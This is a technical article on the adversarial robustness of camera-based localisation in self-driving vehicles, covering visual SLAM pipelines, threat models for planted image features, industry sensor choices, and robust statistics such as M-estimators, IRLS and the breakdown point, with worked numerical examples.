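# Adversarial robustness of camera-based localisation in self-driving vehicles

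## How a vehicle finds its position from camera images

Localisation means estimating a vehicle's pose, which is the position and orientation of the vehicle or of a camera mounted on it. A full pose has six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The rest of the driving software depends on the pose. If it is half a metre off, a path planned from the lane edges on a map will be half a metre off too.

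Satellite positioning rarely gives an accurate enough pose in a city. Buildings block and reflect the signals, which can cause errors of more than 3 metres, according to *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026). *Investigation on Robustness of Vehicle Localization Using Cameras and LiDAR* (Albrecht, Behre et al., 2022) cites earlier work that requires a precision better than 10 centimetres for passenger cars, and adds that a city bus leaves even less margin. Cameras are a cheap way to reach that precision. Software picks out distinctive points in the image, matches them to points in a map or an earlier image, and calculates the camera pose that would make them appear where they do.

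The method depends on those matches. Some are wrong by accident, and an attacker who can change what the camera records can deliberately cause more wrong matches. A localisation system is adversarially robust if its estimated pose stays close to the true pose during such an attack.

### From image to pose

Localisation software usually has two parts. The front end detects features and matches them, and the back end computes the pose from the matches. If the front end produces false matches, the back end can return a wrong pose even when it works correctly.

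*Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, by Xu, Deng and colleagues, describes the sequence of steps in three research systems for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM): ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM and ORB-SLAM3. The first step is to detect features, which are distinctive image points or patches that the software can find again in another image, such as the corner of a window frame or the tip of a painted arrow. Clear sky and clean asphalt have almost none. The detector searches each original image and several smaller copies of it, so that it can find the same corner from near and far.

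The software then computes a descriptor for each feature, a short code that summarises the pixels around it. In these three systems the code is a string of bits, and the software compares two features by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. A low count means that the two patches look alike, but they may still show different points in the world.

The software first predicts the pose, because searching the whole image for every map point would be slow and error-prone. It assumes constant velocity, meaning that the motion since the last frame equals the motion between the previous two frames. It uses the predicted pose to project each map point into the image, then matches the point to the feature with the smallest Hamming distance within a small circle around the projection, normally 15 pixels in radius. When a camera rolls, all the patches in its image rotate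 together, so the software then sorts the matches into twelve bins of 30 degrees by how far each patch has rotated, keeps the three fullest bins and discards the rest.

The projection itself follows the pinhole model, which Werner (2025), in *Applications of Robust Statistics in Autonomous Driving*, gives as the most common camera model for this purpose. A point at $(x, y, z)$ relative to the camera, with $z$ the depth, lands on the pixel

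$$u = f_x\,\frac{x}{z} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y\,\frac{y}{z} + c_y .$$

Here $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the optical centre of the image. Dividing by $z$ makes distant objects look small and move little in the image. It also means a pixel fixes only a direction, because every point along the same ray from the camera lands on that pixel.

The back end now has a list of matches. For match $i$, let $M_i$ be the map point, $m_i$ the pixel where the camera recorded it, $T$ a candidate pose and $\pi$ the projection above. The reprojection error is the pixel distance between the recorded place and the predicted one, and the back end looks for the pose that makes the sum of its squares as small as possible:

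$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T} \sum_i r_i(T)^2, \qquad r_i(T) = \lVert m_i - \pi(T M_i) \rVert .$$

*Outlier-Robust Estimation* (Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of this problem and its justification, which is that the least-squares answer is the maximum-likelihood one when the measurement noise is Gaussian. This assumes that all matches are correct. A mismatch, which pairs features from two different points in the world, produces an error far larger than Gaussian noise of a pixel or two would, and squaring magnifies it. One match that is wrong by 100 pixels adds as much to the sum as 10,000 matches that are each wrong by one pixel. Practical systems therefore use a loss that grows more slowly than the square, or first discard suspect matches with a procedure such as RANSAC (random sample consensus), which fits many small random samples and keeps the fit that most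 of the data support.

Even without bad data, the sum of squares can have several local minima, and fast solvers go downhill from wherever they start. *Advances in Inference and Representation for Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Rosen, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot exploring a multilevel parking garage, where local search can settle on trajectories too distorted to use. No algorithm can efficiently find the best solution in every case, unless P = NP. A good starting guess is therefore very important, and the constant-velocity prediction supplies one as well as narrowing the search for matches.

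All this happens for every frame, and only the current pose changes; the map points stay where they are. When the view has changed enough, the software stores a keyframe. It triangulates new map points from features that appear in several views, and drops points that too few later frames pick up again. Then it runs bundle adjustment, a joint refinement of poses and map points. With $m_{ij}$ for the pixel at which keyframe $j$ recorded point $i$, the problem becomes

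$$\min_{\{T_j\},\{M_i\}} \sum_{i,j} \lVert m_{ij} - \pi(T_j M_i) \rVert^2 .$$

Local bundle adjustment covers keyframes with overlapping views and the map points they share. It can correct an error in a single frame, but it can also introduce an error into the map because it adjusts the positions of the map points.

Loop closure works on the longest timescale. Small errors accumulate as the vehicle drives, so after a few kilometres the estimated path no longer meets itself where the real one does. If the software recognises a place from earlier in the drive, it links the two visits and runs a global bundle adjustment, which spreads the correction over every keyframe and map point. A false recognition triggers the same adjustment and pulls two different places together on the map, which is why Xu and colleagues treat false loop closures as especially dangerous.

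### Why the points must lie at several depths

When a camera moves sideways, nearby points shift more in the image than distant ones. For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 0.3 metres to the right without turning. A point almost straight ahead at 20 metres shifts left by 1,000 × 0.3 / 20 = 15 pixels, while one at 50 metres shifts left by 1,000 × 0.3 / 50 = 6 pixels.

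If the camera instead stays where it was and turns right by about 0.86 degrees, a point near the image centre moves left by 15 pixels, whatever its depth, because the tangent of that angle is 0.015.

Suppose that every usable feature is close to the image centre and 20 metres away, on the front of a building, say. All of them have moved 15 pixels. The sideways shift explains this, the turn explains it, and so does any mixture of the two, such as half the shift with half the turn. The reprojection errors are close to zero in each case, and least squares has hardly any basis for a choice. The point at 50 metres settles the matter. Write $t$ for the shift in metres and $\rho$ for the pixels that come from turning:

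$$50\,t + \rho = 15, \qquad 20\,t + \rho = 6 .$$

Subtracting gives $30\,t = 9$, so the shift is 0.3 metres and there is no turn. A turn alone no longer fits, because even the best-fitting turn moves both points by 10.5 pixels and leaves an error of 4.5 pixels on each.

The spread of depths also sets the precision. Had the second point stood at 25 metres instead of 50, the difference between the two equations would have been only $10\,t$. An error of one pixel in the measured difference would then change the shift by 10 centimetres, the whole of the tolerance for a passenger car, against about 3 centimetres with the point at 50 metres. (A wide field of view helps somewhat too. The same turn moves a point 500 pixels off-centre by nearly 19 pixels, not 15.)

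If the far match is false and the software measures a movement of 15 pixels instead of the true 6, the equations give $t = 0$ and a turn of 0.86 degrees. The estimate replaces the entire sideways shift with a heading error, yet both reprojection errors are exactly zero. A low residual shows that the matches are consistent with the pose, but both can still be wrong. A third point at 100 metres, which truly moved by 3 pixels, would expose the conflict if its own match is correct. This redundancy is the main protection a camera-based estimate has, and it shrinks quickly on a road with few features, or with many features at one distance.

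In the same example, if the predicted pose is 0.3 metres off to the side, the projection of a point 20 metres away falls 15 pixels from the true feature, at the edge of the search circle. The software loses near points first, which provide most of the information about position. If too few matches remain, tracking stops and the system has to search for the vehicle's pose again, which is called relocalisation.

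### Related tasks, and how they fail

Several tasks rest on the same ingredients, and an attack on one need not work on another.

Map-based localisation compares the current camera image with a stored map. Albrecht and colleagues describe high-definition maps that record the positions of sign posts, street lamps and traffic lights to within centimetres. The vehicle detects these landmarks and calculates the position and orientation that best match them to the map. Because the map is fixed, errors in earlier position estimates do not add to later ones. The method is weaker on streets that have changed since the survey and on stretches with few landmarks.

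Visual odometry estimates motion from one frame to the next and needs no map, but its position estimate drifts as errors add up. At ten frames per second, a constant error of one millimetre per frame comes to 36 metres after an hour. According to Werner, odometry requires only that neighbouring poses fit together, while SLAM requires the whole trajectory to be consistent. Visual SLAM builds its map during the drive and uses loop closures to limit drift. A bad feature may become a point in that map and so persist after the frame in which it appeared.

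Visual place recognition searches stored images for one that shows the same place as the current camera image. The matched image gives at best a rough location, and the match is usually either right or wrong, with few partly correct results. SLAM systems use place recognition to propose loop closures, and a vehicle that has lost track of its pose can use it to restart localisation.

A pose network takes one or more images and outputs the pose directly. It outputs no feature matches or reprojection errors, so the checks in the geometric pipeline cannot be applied unless the designer adds a second, geometric estimate. Hybrid systems are common. In these, a neural network detects or matches the features, and a conventional back end solves for the pose.

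### Three sources of bad matches

Most bad matches are accidents. For cameras, Werner lists changes of illumination, shadows cast by the vehicle itself, saturation, shaking, motion blur and poor focus. He lists moving objects and places that look alike for lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), but they trouble cameras for the same reasons. Identical windows in a row produce nearly equal descriptors, so the correct one may not have the smallest Hamming distance. Albrecht and colleagues note that a detector relying on lidar alone can mistake a pedestrian who is standing still for a lamp post, and so use a landmark that later moves. It may also match a tree to a sign post of equal radius. To prevent such errors, they checked each pole-like object against a camera image in which a neural network had labelled every pixel.

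Accidental matching errors often point in different directions, which makes them stand out against the correct matches. But on a façade with repeated windows, the software may match each window to the next one along, and then every match is wrong by the same amount and in the same direction.

An adversary can also cause mismatches by planting a patch that resembles something else in the scene or the map, or that attracts matches that belong elsewhere. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked visual SLAM with an inconspicuous patch. If the resulting errors are scattered, they harm the position estimate much as accidental ones do, but the adversary can choose when and where they occur, including on a stretch of road with few genuine features to match.

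The harder case is a set of planted features that agree on a false pose. In the calculation above, this would mean moving the near points by 15 pixels and the far ones by 6 while the vehicle stands still. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction, and reported that it caused serious deviations in feature-based visual odometry in simulation. Antonante and colleagues formulate the usual rule for rejecting outliers (matches that do not fit the assumed noise) as a search for the estimate that fits the most measurements within a set tolerance. When errors are accidental, the largest consistent set is nearly always the true one. But if planted features outnumber the genuine features that the back end uses, the rule can discard the genuine ones as outliers and return a false pose with small residuals.

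However, the outcome depends on where the features are as well as how many there are. As the two-point calculation shows, a single false match at 50 metres can wrongly settle what all the points at 20 metres leave undetermined.

### What an adversary may know and control

Claims about attacks and defences mean little without a statement of what the adversary can do. For localisation, control comes in three main forms.

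Control of the scene is the weakest form of control and the most realistic. Xu and colleagues consider stickers on ordinary objects, objects at the roadside and, indoors, projected light. This adversary never touches the vehicle, and has to cope with viewing angle, weather and everything else in the camera's view. Control of the image is stronger, because the adversary can change any pixel before the front end processes it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) applies small perturbations to the input of a SLAM system that uses a neural network. In a real car, this would require access to the camera's data link or the computer behind it. Control of the map means altering the stored points or landmarks. An adversary could do this by breaking into a map server. In visual SLAM, control of the scene can also give an adversary some control of the map, because a planted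 feature that stays in view long enough becomes a map point.

Researchers sort an attacker's knowledge of the target system into three levels, which *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar perception, defines. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including its architecture, parameter values and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this. A black-box attacker has no access to the inside of the system and usually compensates with more queries, which are inputs submitted to observe the output. Among the attacks on the AI components of driving systems that *SoK* (2022) reviewed, 66.7% assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box. Most of that literature concerns tasks other than localisation, and black-box work was only then becoming more common.

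The labels "black-box" and "white-box" leave out much of what an adversary knows and can do. *TwinIR* (2026), an attack on networks that map the lanes while the vehicle drives, counts as black-box, yet its adversary has sensor data from the target scene and may query the victim's model before the attack. During the attack, the adversary can only place two infrared sources beside the road. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the adversary who uses printed patches has full white-box access to the model but is also confined to the roadside. An adversary can therefore know a lot about a system while having little control during the attack, and a result holds only for the combination of knowledge and control that the experimenters assumed.

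Xu and colleagues assume a grey-box adversary who knows which SLAM system the victim runs, has similar hardware, and drives the route beforehand to collect images. The adversary does not have the system's internal settings or the victim's camera frames. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot that runs published software, but knowing the SLAM system is a large assumption for a commercial vehicle, since manufacturers seldom say how their localisation works.

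### Cameras in deployed vehicles

Most autonomous vehicles do not rely on cameras alone to find their position and orientation. When the satellite signal fails, software can estimate the vehicle's path from inertial measurements of acceleration and rotation, but as *Odyssey* (2025) notes, the errors accumulate. Matching lidar scans to a detailed three-dimensional map corrects these errors, and combined with satellite positioning it reaches centimetre accuracy. However, *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) points out that dense lidar maps are expensive to make, maintain and extend, which makes matching camera images to a map attractive.

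Some vehicles do not use cameras for localisation. The research car in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025), which runs the open-source Autoware software, matches lidar scans to a stored map and also uses wheel odometry, inertial data and satellite positioning. A planted visual feature would not directly affect the car's pose estimate.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, says on its website that its vehicles match custom maps with live sensor data instead of relying solely on GPS, but it does not specify which sensors they use for the matching. It adds that two inertial systems cross-check each other. Its sixth-generation system combines cameras, imaging radar and lidar (Waymo, 2026), with a reported 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars (AI Magazine, 2025). Waymo builds its maps from lidar drives (Waymo,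 2020), so it probably uses lidar for the matching, though a map made with lidar can also hold landmarks that a camera detects.

Cameras are much more central at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Mobileye estimates that over 8 million vehicles contributed 34.5 billion miles of road data to its maps that year, and it lists accurate localisation among the uses. According to Mobileye's *Road Experience Management*, the maps are camera-based and favour local accuracy over accuracy in global coordinates. In an older description by the mapping company HERE, *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, the vehicle locates itself by detecting the landmarks stored in the map. This is the localisation against a stored map described above, on a very large scale. The "centimeter-level detail" in the annual report refers to the map, not to the accuracy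 of the vehicle's pose.

The best evidence of how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, localises its vehicles comes from job advertisements. Zoox sought an engineer to improve the machine-learning systems that use cameras for localisation, and in another advertisement, *Manager, Localization*, it asked for SLAM experience with cameras, lidar or both. Cameras evidently contribute to the pose estimate, but the advertisements don't show how heavily camera data is weighted or what happens when it conflicts with lidar data.

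Tesla has gone furthest in relying on cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes its Cybercab as having eight cameras and no lidar or radar. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the company has also replaced its modular software with an end-to-end network, which goes from sensor data to driving decisions without separately engineered stages. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a secondhand summary of a talk by Tesla's head of AI, adds maps and data on the car's own motion to the inputs. It is unclear from these accounts whether the network ever computes an explicit pose. If it does not, an attack on a pose estimator has no exact counterpart in a Tesla, but a planted feature would still alter the camera images, which are the car's main view of the road.

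## Robust statistics and the breakdown point, from the 1960s to the 1990s

The methods that a localisation system's back end uses to handle bad matches come largely from robust statistics. Statisticians developed that field from the 1960s on to handle gross errors in data, and they mostly had accidents in mind, such as a misread instrument or a misplaced decimal point. Computer vision researchers adopted these methods in the 1980s and 1990s and added some of their own.

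An example with one unknown shows most of what these methods do. Suppose the only unknown part of a vehicle's pose is its sideways offset from the middle of the lane, and each matched feature gives a separate estimate of it. The vehicle is exactly in the middle. Seven genuine features give −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.1 metres. An adversary has planted three more, each giving 2.0 metres.

Least squares picks the offset $T$ that minimises $\sum_i (x_i - T)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean, which here is 0.60 metres, six times the tolerance for a passenger car. Each feature pulls on the estimate in proportion to its residual, so a single feature can shift the estimate by any amount. Changing one of the ten values by 20 metres moves the mean by 2 metres, and changing it by 200 metres moves the mean by 20. Stewart (1999) points out more generally, in *Robust Parameter Estimation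 in Computer Vision*, that gross errors have no upper limit, so they do not average out as small noise does.

The median of the same ten values is 0.025 metres, and it would be the same if the planted features gave 2 kilometres. But a pose has six numbers, which the software has to compute jointly from all the matches, and poses have no order from smallest to largest. The method therefore has to use the residuals.

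### Replacing the square

Peter Huber proposed the standard solution in 1964. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses, as least squares does, but with a loss $\rho$ that grows more slowly than the square:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \rho\!\left(\frac{r_i(\theta)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown (the offset, or a whole pose), $r_i$ is the residual of match $i$, and $\sigma$ is the scale, the typical size of a residual from an uncorrupted match.

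The derivative $\psi = \rho'$ gives the strength with which a data point pulls on the estimate. Statisticians measure that pull with the influence function. Werner gives the formal version: add a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of data at the value $x$ to the distribution $P$, and divide the change in the estimate by $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(P)}{\varepsilon},$$

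where $\delta_x$ puts all its probability on $x$. For an M-estimator of a single offset this is proportional to $\psi$. Under least squares $\psi(r) = r$, so the influence has no limit. A robust loss keeps it bounded.

Localisation software mostly uses five losses. All five are approximately $r^2/2$ near zero, and $k$ in the table is the residual at which each starts to differ clearly from that square. The weight is $w(r) = \psi(r)/r$.

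| Loss | $\rho(r)$ | Weight $w(r)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Huber | $r^2/2$ up to $k$, then $k\lvert r\rvert - k^2/2$ | 1 up to $k$, then $k/\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Cauchy | $\frac{k^2}{2}\ln\!\big(1+(r/k)^2\big)$ | $\dfrac{1}{1+(r/k)^2}$ |
| Geman-McClure | $\frac{k^2}{2}\cdot\dfrac{r^2}{k^2+r^2}$ | $\dfrac{1}{\big(1+(r/k)^2\big)^2}$ |
| Tukey | $\frac{k^2}{6}\big[1-(1-(r/k)^2)^3\big]$ up to $k$, then $k^2/6$ | $\big(1-(r/k)^2\big)^2$ up to $k$, then 0 |
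| Truncated quadratic | $r^2/2$ up to $k$, then $k^2/2$ | 1 up to $k$, then 0 |

The differences show at large residuals. Under least squares, a feature with a residual of $3k$ pulls on the estimate with strength $3k$. Huber's loss reduces this pull to $k$, the Cauchy loss to $0.3k$ and the Geman-McClure loss to $0.03k$, while the other two losses remove it altogether.

A loss is redescending if a measurement's pull on the estimate falls back towards zero as its residual grows. Every loss in the table is redescending except Huber's, whose pull rises to $k$ and stays there. Zhang (2025), in *Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference*, a study of faulty satellite-positioning measurements, lists Huber with Tukey as "hard-redescending", which is wrong for Huber. The difference matters here because a planted feature 2 metres out has no effect on a Tukey estimate near zero but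 keeps pulling a Huber estimate, however far out it is.

### Solving by reweighting

With the weights in the table, ordinary least-squares software can solve the problem. Das and Gross (2022) show why in *Analysis of Scale-Variant Robust Kernel Optimization for Non-linear Least Squares Problems*. The derivative of the weighted square $w r^2/2$ is $w\,r\,\partial r/\partial\theta$, which equals the derivative of the robust loss, $\rho'(r)\,\partial r/\partial\theta$, when $w = \rho'(r)/r$.

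But the weights depend on the residuals, which depend on the estimate. Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) therefore computes residuals from the current estimate, turns them into weights, solves the weighted least-squares problem for a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For a single offset, the new estimate is the weighted mean $\sum w_i x_i / \sum w_i$.

With Huber's loss, a threshold of 0.2 metres and the mean as the starting point, the successive estimates from the ten features are 0.60, 0.31, 0.15, 0.095 and 0.086 metres. The last is the final answer to three decimals, as a hand calculation confirms. Each of the three planted features has the maximum influence of 0.2, for a total of 0.6. The seven genuine features, whose values add up to zero, have an opposing influence of $7T$, where $T$ is the estimate. The two balance at $T = 0.6/7 \approx 0.086$ metres.

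Tukey's loss with a cut-off of 1 metre does better, but the result depends on where IRLS starts. When the estimate is 0, the planted features have residuals of 2 metres and get no weight, so the genuine features keep the estimate at 0. When the estimate is 2.0 metres, the genuine features get no weight, and IRLS stays at 2.0. IRLS reaches the correct answer from starting estimates up to about 1.03 metres, and the adversary's answer from those beyond about 1.04 metres.

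Both answers are local minima of the same total loss. The one at 0 is much lower, since it rejects three features and not seven, but IRLS can settle at either, depending on where it starts. The second minimum exists because the loss rejects features outright. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Robust M-Estimators with Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization*, observe that a loss can fully reject large residuals only if its gradient vanishes there, and that such a loss cannot be convex. Huber's loss is convex, so for a single offset it leads to the same answer from every start, but it never entirely ignores any feature.

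For a pose, the trouble is worse. The sum of squares already has several local minima, and Rosen and colleagues warn that robust losses tend to add to them. They also point out that the usual ways of finding a starting point are themselves untrustworthy when the data may contain outliers. One remedy is to obtain the start from a different kind of computation. Rondao, Aouf and colleagues (2020), in *Robust On-Manifold Optimization for Uncooperative Space Relative Navigation with a Single Camera*, estimated the pose of a tumbling satellite in this way. A classifier first picked the stored view that looked most like the camera image, which gave a rough pose, and only then did the software refine it by minimising robust losses over feature matches. A car has its motion prediction for the same purpose, with the weakness that an error in the last pose goes into the next start. (Later methods such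 as graduated non-convexity begin with a convex loss and deform it gradually.)

### The scale decides what counts as an outlier

Every loss in the table needs a value for $k$, normally a multiple of the scale $\sigma$. The choice of multiple trades robustness against efficiency. Efficiency is the smallest possible variance of an estimate divided by the robust estimator's variance when the noise is clean. For 95% efficiency, Zhang's table gives a $k$ of about 1.35σ for Huber, 2.38σ for Cauchy and 4.69σ for Tukey. For 80%, the values are 0.53σ, 1.14σ and 3.14σ.

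The scale often has to be estimated from the same contaminated data. Das and Gross note that setting it by hand is difficult and often a matter of trial and error. They and Stewart both describe versions of a common alternative, which is to take the median of the absolute residuals from a robust first fit and divide it by about 0.675, so that it matches the standard deviation for Gaussian noise. In the ten-feature example, the median absolute residual around the median is 0.075 metres, so the estimated scale is 0.11 metres and the Tukey cut-off for 95% efficiency is 0.52 metres. Stewart advises fixing the scale after the first few rounds of IRLS so that it does not keep changing while the iteration converges.

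A cut-off of 0.52 metres easily excludes features at 2.0 metres, but an adversary who knows or guesses the cut-off would choose a smaller value. If the three planted features are at 0.3 metres instead, Tukey's loss with its original cut-off of 1 metre gives 0.086 metres, up from 0, and the cut-off of 0.52 metres gives 0.07 metres. Only a much tighter cut-off, such as 0.25 metres, rejects the planted features again and gives 0.

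Under a redescending loss, planted features with large errors are therefore harmless, but those with moderate errors can still shift the estimate. With the 1-metre cut-off, three planted features do the most damage when their residuals are about 0.58 metres, where a residual has the most influence. They then shift the estimate by 0.13 metres, which exceeds the 10-centimetre tolerance, even though the estimate starts at the true position and seven of the ten features are correct.

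Stewart reports that vision researchers often set the tuning constants much lower than statisticians recommend for efficiency, because they care more about outliers just beyond the noise. Lower constants also help against moderately false measurements from an attacker. But a cut-off close to the ordinary noise level discards some correct features too, and on a road with few features the software may need them.

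In the third case, the planted features are back at 2.0 metres, but there are now six of them, against four genuine ones at −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05 metres. The table compares the three cases, with all estimates in metres.

| Estimator | Three planted at 2.0 | Three planted at 0.3 | Six planted at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| Median | 0.025 | 0.025 | 2.00 |
| Huber, threshold 0.2 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 1.87 |
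| Tukey, cut-off 1, started at 0 | 0 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Tukey, cut-off 1, started at the planted value | 2.00 | 0.086 | 2.00 |

The median and Huber's estimate now follow the planted features. Tukey's loss still gives 0 when IRLS starts at 0, but only because IRLS gets stuck there. The total loss is lower at 2.0 metres, where the estimate rejects four features instead of six. A better optimiser would therefore find the false position, and a solver that certifies the best solution would certify it. In this case, only the correct starting point protects the vehicle, and it has to come from information outside the ten features.

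### The breakdown point

The breakdown point puts a number on the failure in the last column. According to Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968 and 1971, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1982 and 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* states that form as follows. Take a sample $x$ of $n$ data points, let an adversary replace any $m$ of them with arbitrary values to make a sample $y$, and find the smallest $m$ for which the estimate can move without limit:

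$$\varepsilon^*(T, x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{\, m : \sup_{y}\, \lVert T(x) - T(y) \rVert = \infty \Big\}.$$

For the mean, $m$ is 1, and the breakdown point $1/n$ approaches zero as the sample grows. For the median of ten values it is 5/10. (Some authors count the largest number of corrupted points that an estimator survives, not the smallest that defeats it. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, does so, which makes the median's breakdown point 4/10.)

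No reasonable estimator can have a breakdown point above one half in general. As Stewart explains, an adversary who controls more than half the data can arrange it so that a fit through the false points minimises the objective. The last column of the table shows this happening with six planted features.

The definition of the breakdown point involves a worst case, which is relevant to attacks, but it registers only unlimited errors, and smaller ones also matter to a vehicle. The earlier estimate of 0.13 metres is not a breakdown, though it could put a wheel over a lane marking. In Stewart's example, points come from two surfaces, one of which contributes just over half. The least-median-of-squares line, a fit with the best possible breakdown point, lies close to neither surface.

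Second, the breakdown point depends on how many data points are corrupted and ignores small changes to all of them. Werner illustrates this with a table of four measurements that have three entries each. Lowering every entry by 1 is a small perturbation, with a norm of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, and an adversarial attack with a modest budget could produce it. But it corrupts all four measurements, a case that breakdown analysis does not consider. Replacing a single measurement completely corrupts only one in four but has a larger norm, $\sqrt{61} \approx 7.8$. An adversary who controls the image could choose to change every measurement slightly. If every feature in the lane example shifted by 0.1 metres, the mean, the median and every M-estimate (from a start shifted by the same amount) would also shift by 0.1 metres, and the residuals would not change. Werner therefore agrees with earlier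 authors that a high breakdown point does not guarantee adversarial robustness.

### Zero, nearly half, or somewhere between

Three published statements about the breakdown point of M-estimators differ, but they can all be right because they are about different problems. Tzoumas, Antonante and Carlone (2019), in *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception*, put it at zero because a single bad outlier can compromise the result. Xu, Tao and Xu (2019), in *Multi-view Intact Space Learning*, give nearly 50% for the Cauchy estimator. Rosen and colleagues write that, with a suitable loss, an M-estimator provably resists some bounded fraction of outliers.

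The high figure applies to location problems, where each data point directly measures the unknown, as in the lane example. Huber (1984) settled this case in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*. The breakdown point is 1/2 if $\psi$ is bounded and never decreases, as with Huber's loss, or if $\psi$ redescends but the loss grows without limit, as with the Cauchy loss. It is typically slightly lower for bounded losses, such as Tukey's or the truncated quadratic.

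The shortfall follows from comparing the total loss at the true value with the total loss at a far value on which $m$ of the $n$ features have been planted to agree. If a bounded loss is rescaled so that its maximum is 1, an estimate at the far value has a total loss of $n - m$, one unit for each genuine feature it rejects. An estimate at the true value has a total loss of $m$ plus a small amount $A$, because the genuine features disagree slightly among themselves. The far value therefore has the lower loss when $m + A > n - m$, or $m > (n - A)/2$. $A$ grows as the genuine features scatter more widely relative to the cut-off. With a Tukey cut-off of only 0.1 metres in the lane example, $A$ is about 3.2, and four planted features out of ten are enough. A cut-off that is too tight therefore makes the estimate vulnerable to a different attack from one that is too loose.

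Zero is the right figure for many regression problems, in which each measurement depends on the unknown through a multiplier that differs from point to point. The sideways shift of a camera is such a problem. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as before, a shift of $t$ metres moves a point at depth $z$ by $at$ pixels, with $a = 1000/z$. At 20 metres the multiplier is 50 pixels per metre, and at 2 metres it is 500. The M-estimate of $t$ now solves

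$$\sum_i a_i\,\psi(y_i - a_i t) = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is the measured movement. A robust loss limits $\psi$, but nothing limits the $a_i$ in front of it. Statisticians call the power that a measurement gets from such a multiplier its leverage.

Suppose that the vehicle is standing still and that nine genuine points at 20 metres correctly show no movement. A tenth, planted point, which the software places 2 metres away, moves by 150 pixels. Least squares estimates that the vehicle has shifted by 0.275 metres, and Huber's loss with a threshold of 2 pixels does worse, at 0.296 metres. A one-metre shift would move each genuine point by 50 pixels and the planted point by 500. Huber's loss therefore caps each genuine point's influence on the estimate at 50 × 2 = 100, or 900 for all nine. The planted point matches that with a residual of only 1.8 pixels, since 500 × 1.8 = 900. As a result, it looks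 like an inlier, while the nine genuine points, each with a residual of 14.8 pixels, look like outliers.

If the planted point had moved by 1,500 pixels, the estimate would be 3 metres, and larger movements would increase it without limit. Adding genuine points does not help in principle, because the adversary can plant a nearer point. A single planted point can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong however many points there are, so the breakdown point is zero. Stewart attributes the zero breakdown point to the fact that an outlier far from the rest of the data in the independent variables can rotate the fit until it passes through or close to the outlier.

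The choice of loss still matters. With Tukey's loss and a cut-off of 5 pixels, the correct answer has a lower total loss than the false one because it rejects one point rather than nine. The false answer is still a local minimum, so which of the two IRLS reaches depends on the start. Stewart concludes that the low breakdown point of M-estimators "can be misleading", since a robust start and a quickly redescending loss avoid the failure. The MM-estimators that Werner describes take this approach. They begin with a highly robust fit, estimate a robust scale from it, and then apply a bounded loss. "Some bounded fraction" is an accurate description for this kind of estimator.

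The Cauchy loss grows without limit, so in regression a single point with enough leverage can determine the fit, and the formal breakdown point there is also zero. But the loss grows so slowly that, with $k$ at 2 pixels, the planted point in the example would have to move about 160 million pixels to make a shift of 0.3 metres the best fit, which is more than any camera image allows. Xu, Tao and Xu quote the figure of nearly 50% but use the loss in a model that fits whole matrices, where the result for location does not automatically apply.

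| Problem | Loss or method | Breakdown point in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Least squares | 0 |
| Location | Huber, Cauchy | 1/2 |
| Location | Tukey, Geman-McClure, truncated quadratic | Slightly below 1/2 |
| Regression, adversary chooses the multipliers | Huber, Cauchy | 0 |
| Regression, adversary chooses the multipliers | GM-estimators | At most 1/(p + 1) for p unknowns |
| Regression, adversary chooses the multipliers | Least median of squares | 1/2 |

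Generalised M-estimators (GM-estimators) reduce the weight of a point if its residual is large or its multiplier is unusual. Stewart cites a limit of $1/(p+1)$ on their breakdown point, which is one in seven for the six parameters of a pose. They also throw away some of the best information, since an uncorrupted point at 2 metres gives by far the most accurate measurement of a sideways shift.

### What an adversary can reach in a camera system

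Whether a vehicle's breakdown point is closer to zero or to one half depends on whether the adversary can choose the regressors, meaning the multipliers. Applying the regression results to cameras in this way is an inference. The closest published remark is Werner's, on localisation from range measurements. He separates errors in the measured ranges, which corrupt the responses, from wrong receiver coordinates or clock offsets, which corrupt the regressors.

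A false match to an existing map point falls in the first group, because it changes only the pixel, and therefore the residual. The map already fixes the point's position and hence its multiplier at a given pose. The adversary can still pick the map points with the most leverage, such as a bollard close to the kerb, but cannot add leverage that the scene lacks. For a single shift and Huber's loss, planted matches can drag the estimate without limit once their multipliers add up to more than those of the honest matches. Nine honest points at 20 metres have multipliers totalling 450, so one planted match to a point at 2 metres, with a multiplier of 500, is enough. It would not be enough if the honest points also included one at 2 metres. Researchers later computed the breakdown point in this way for the measurements of an actual vehicle model.

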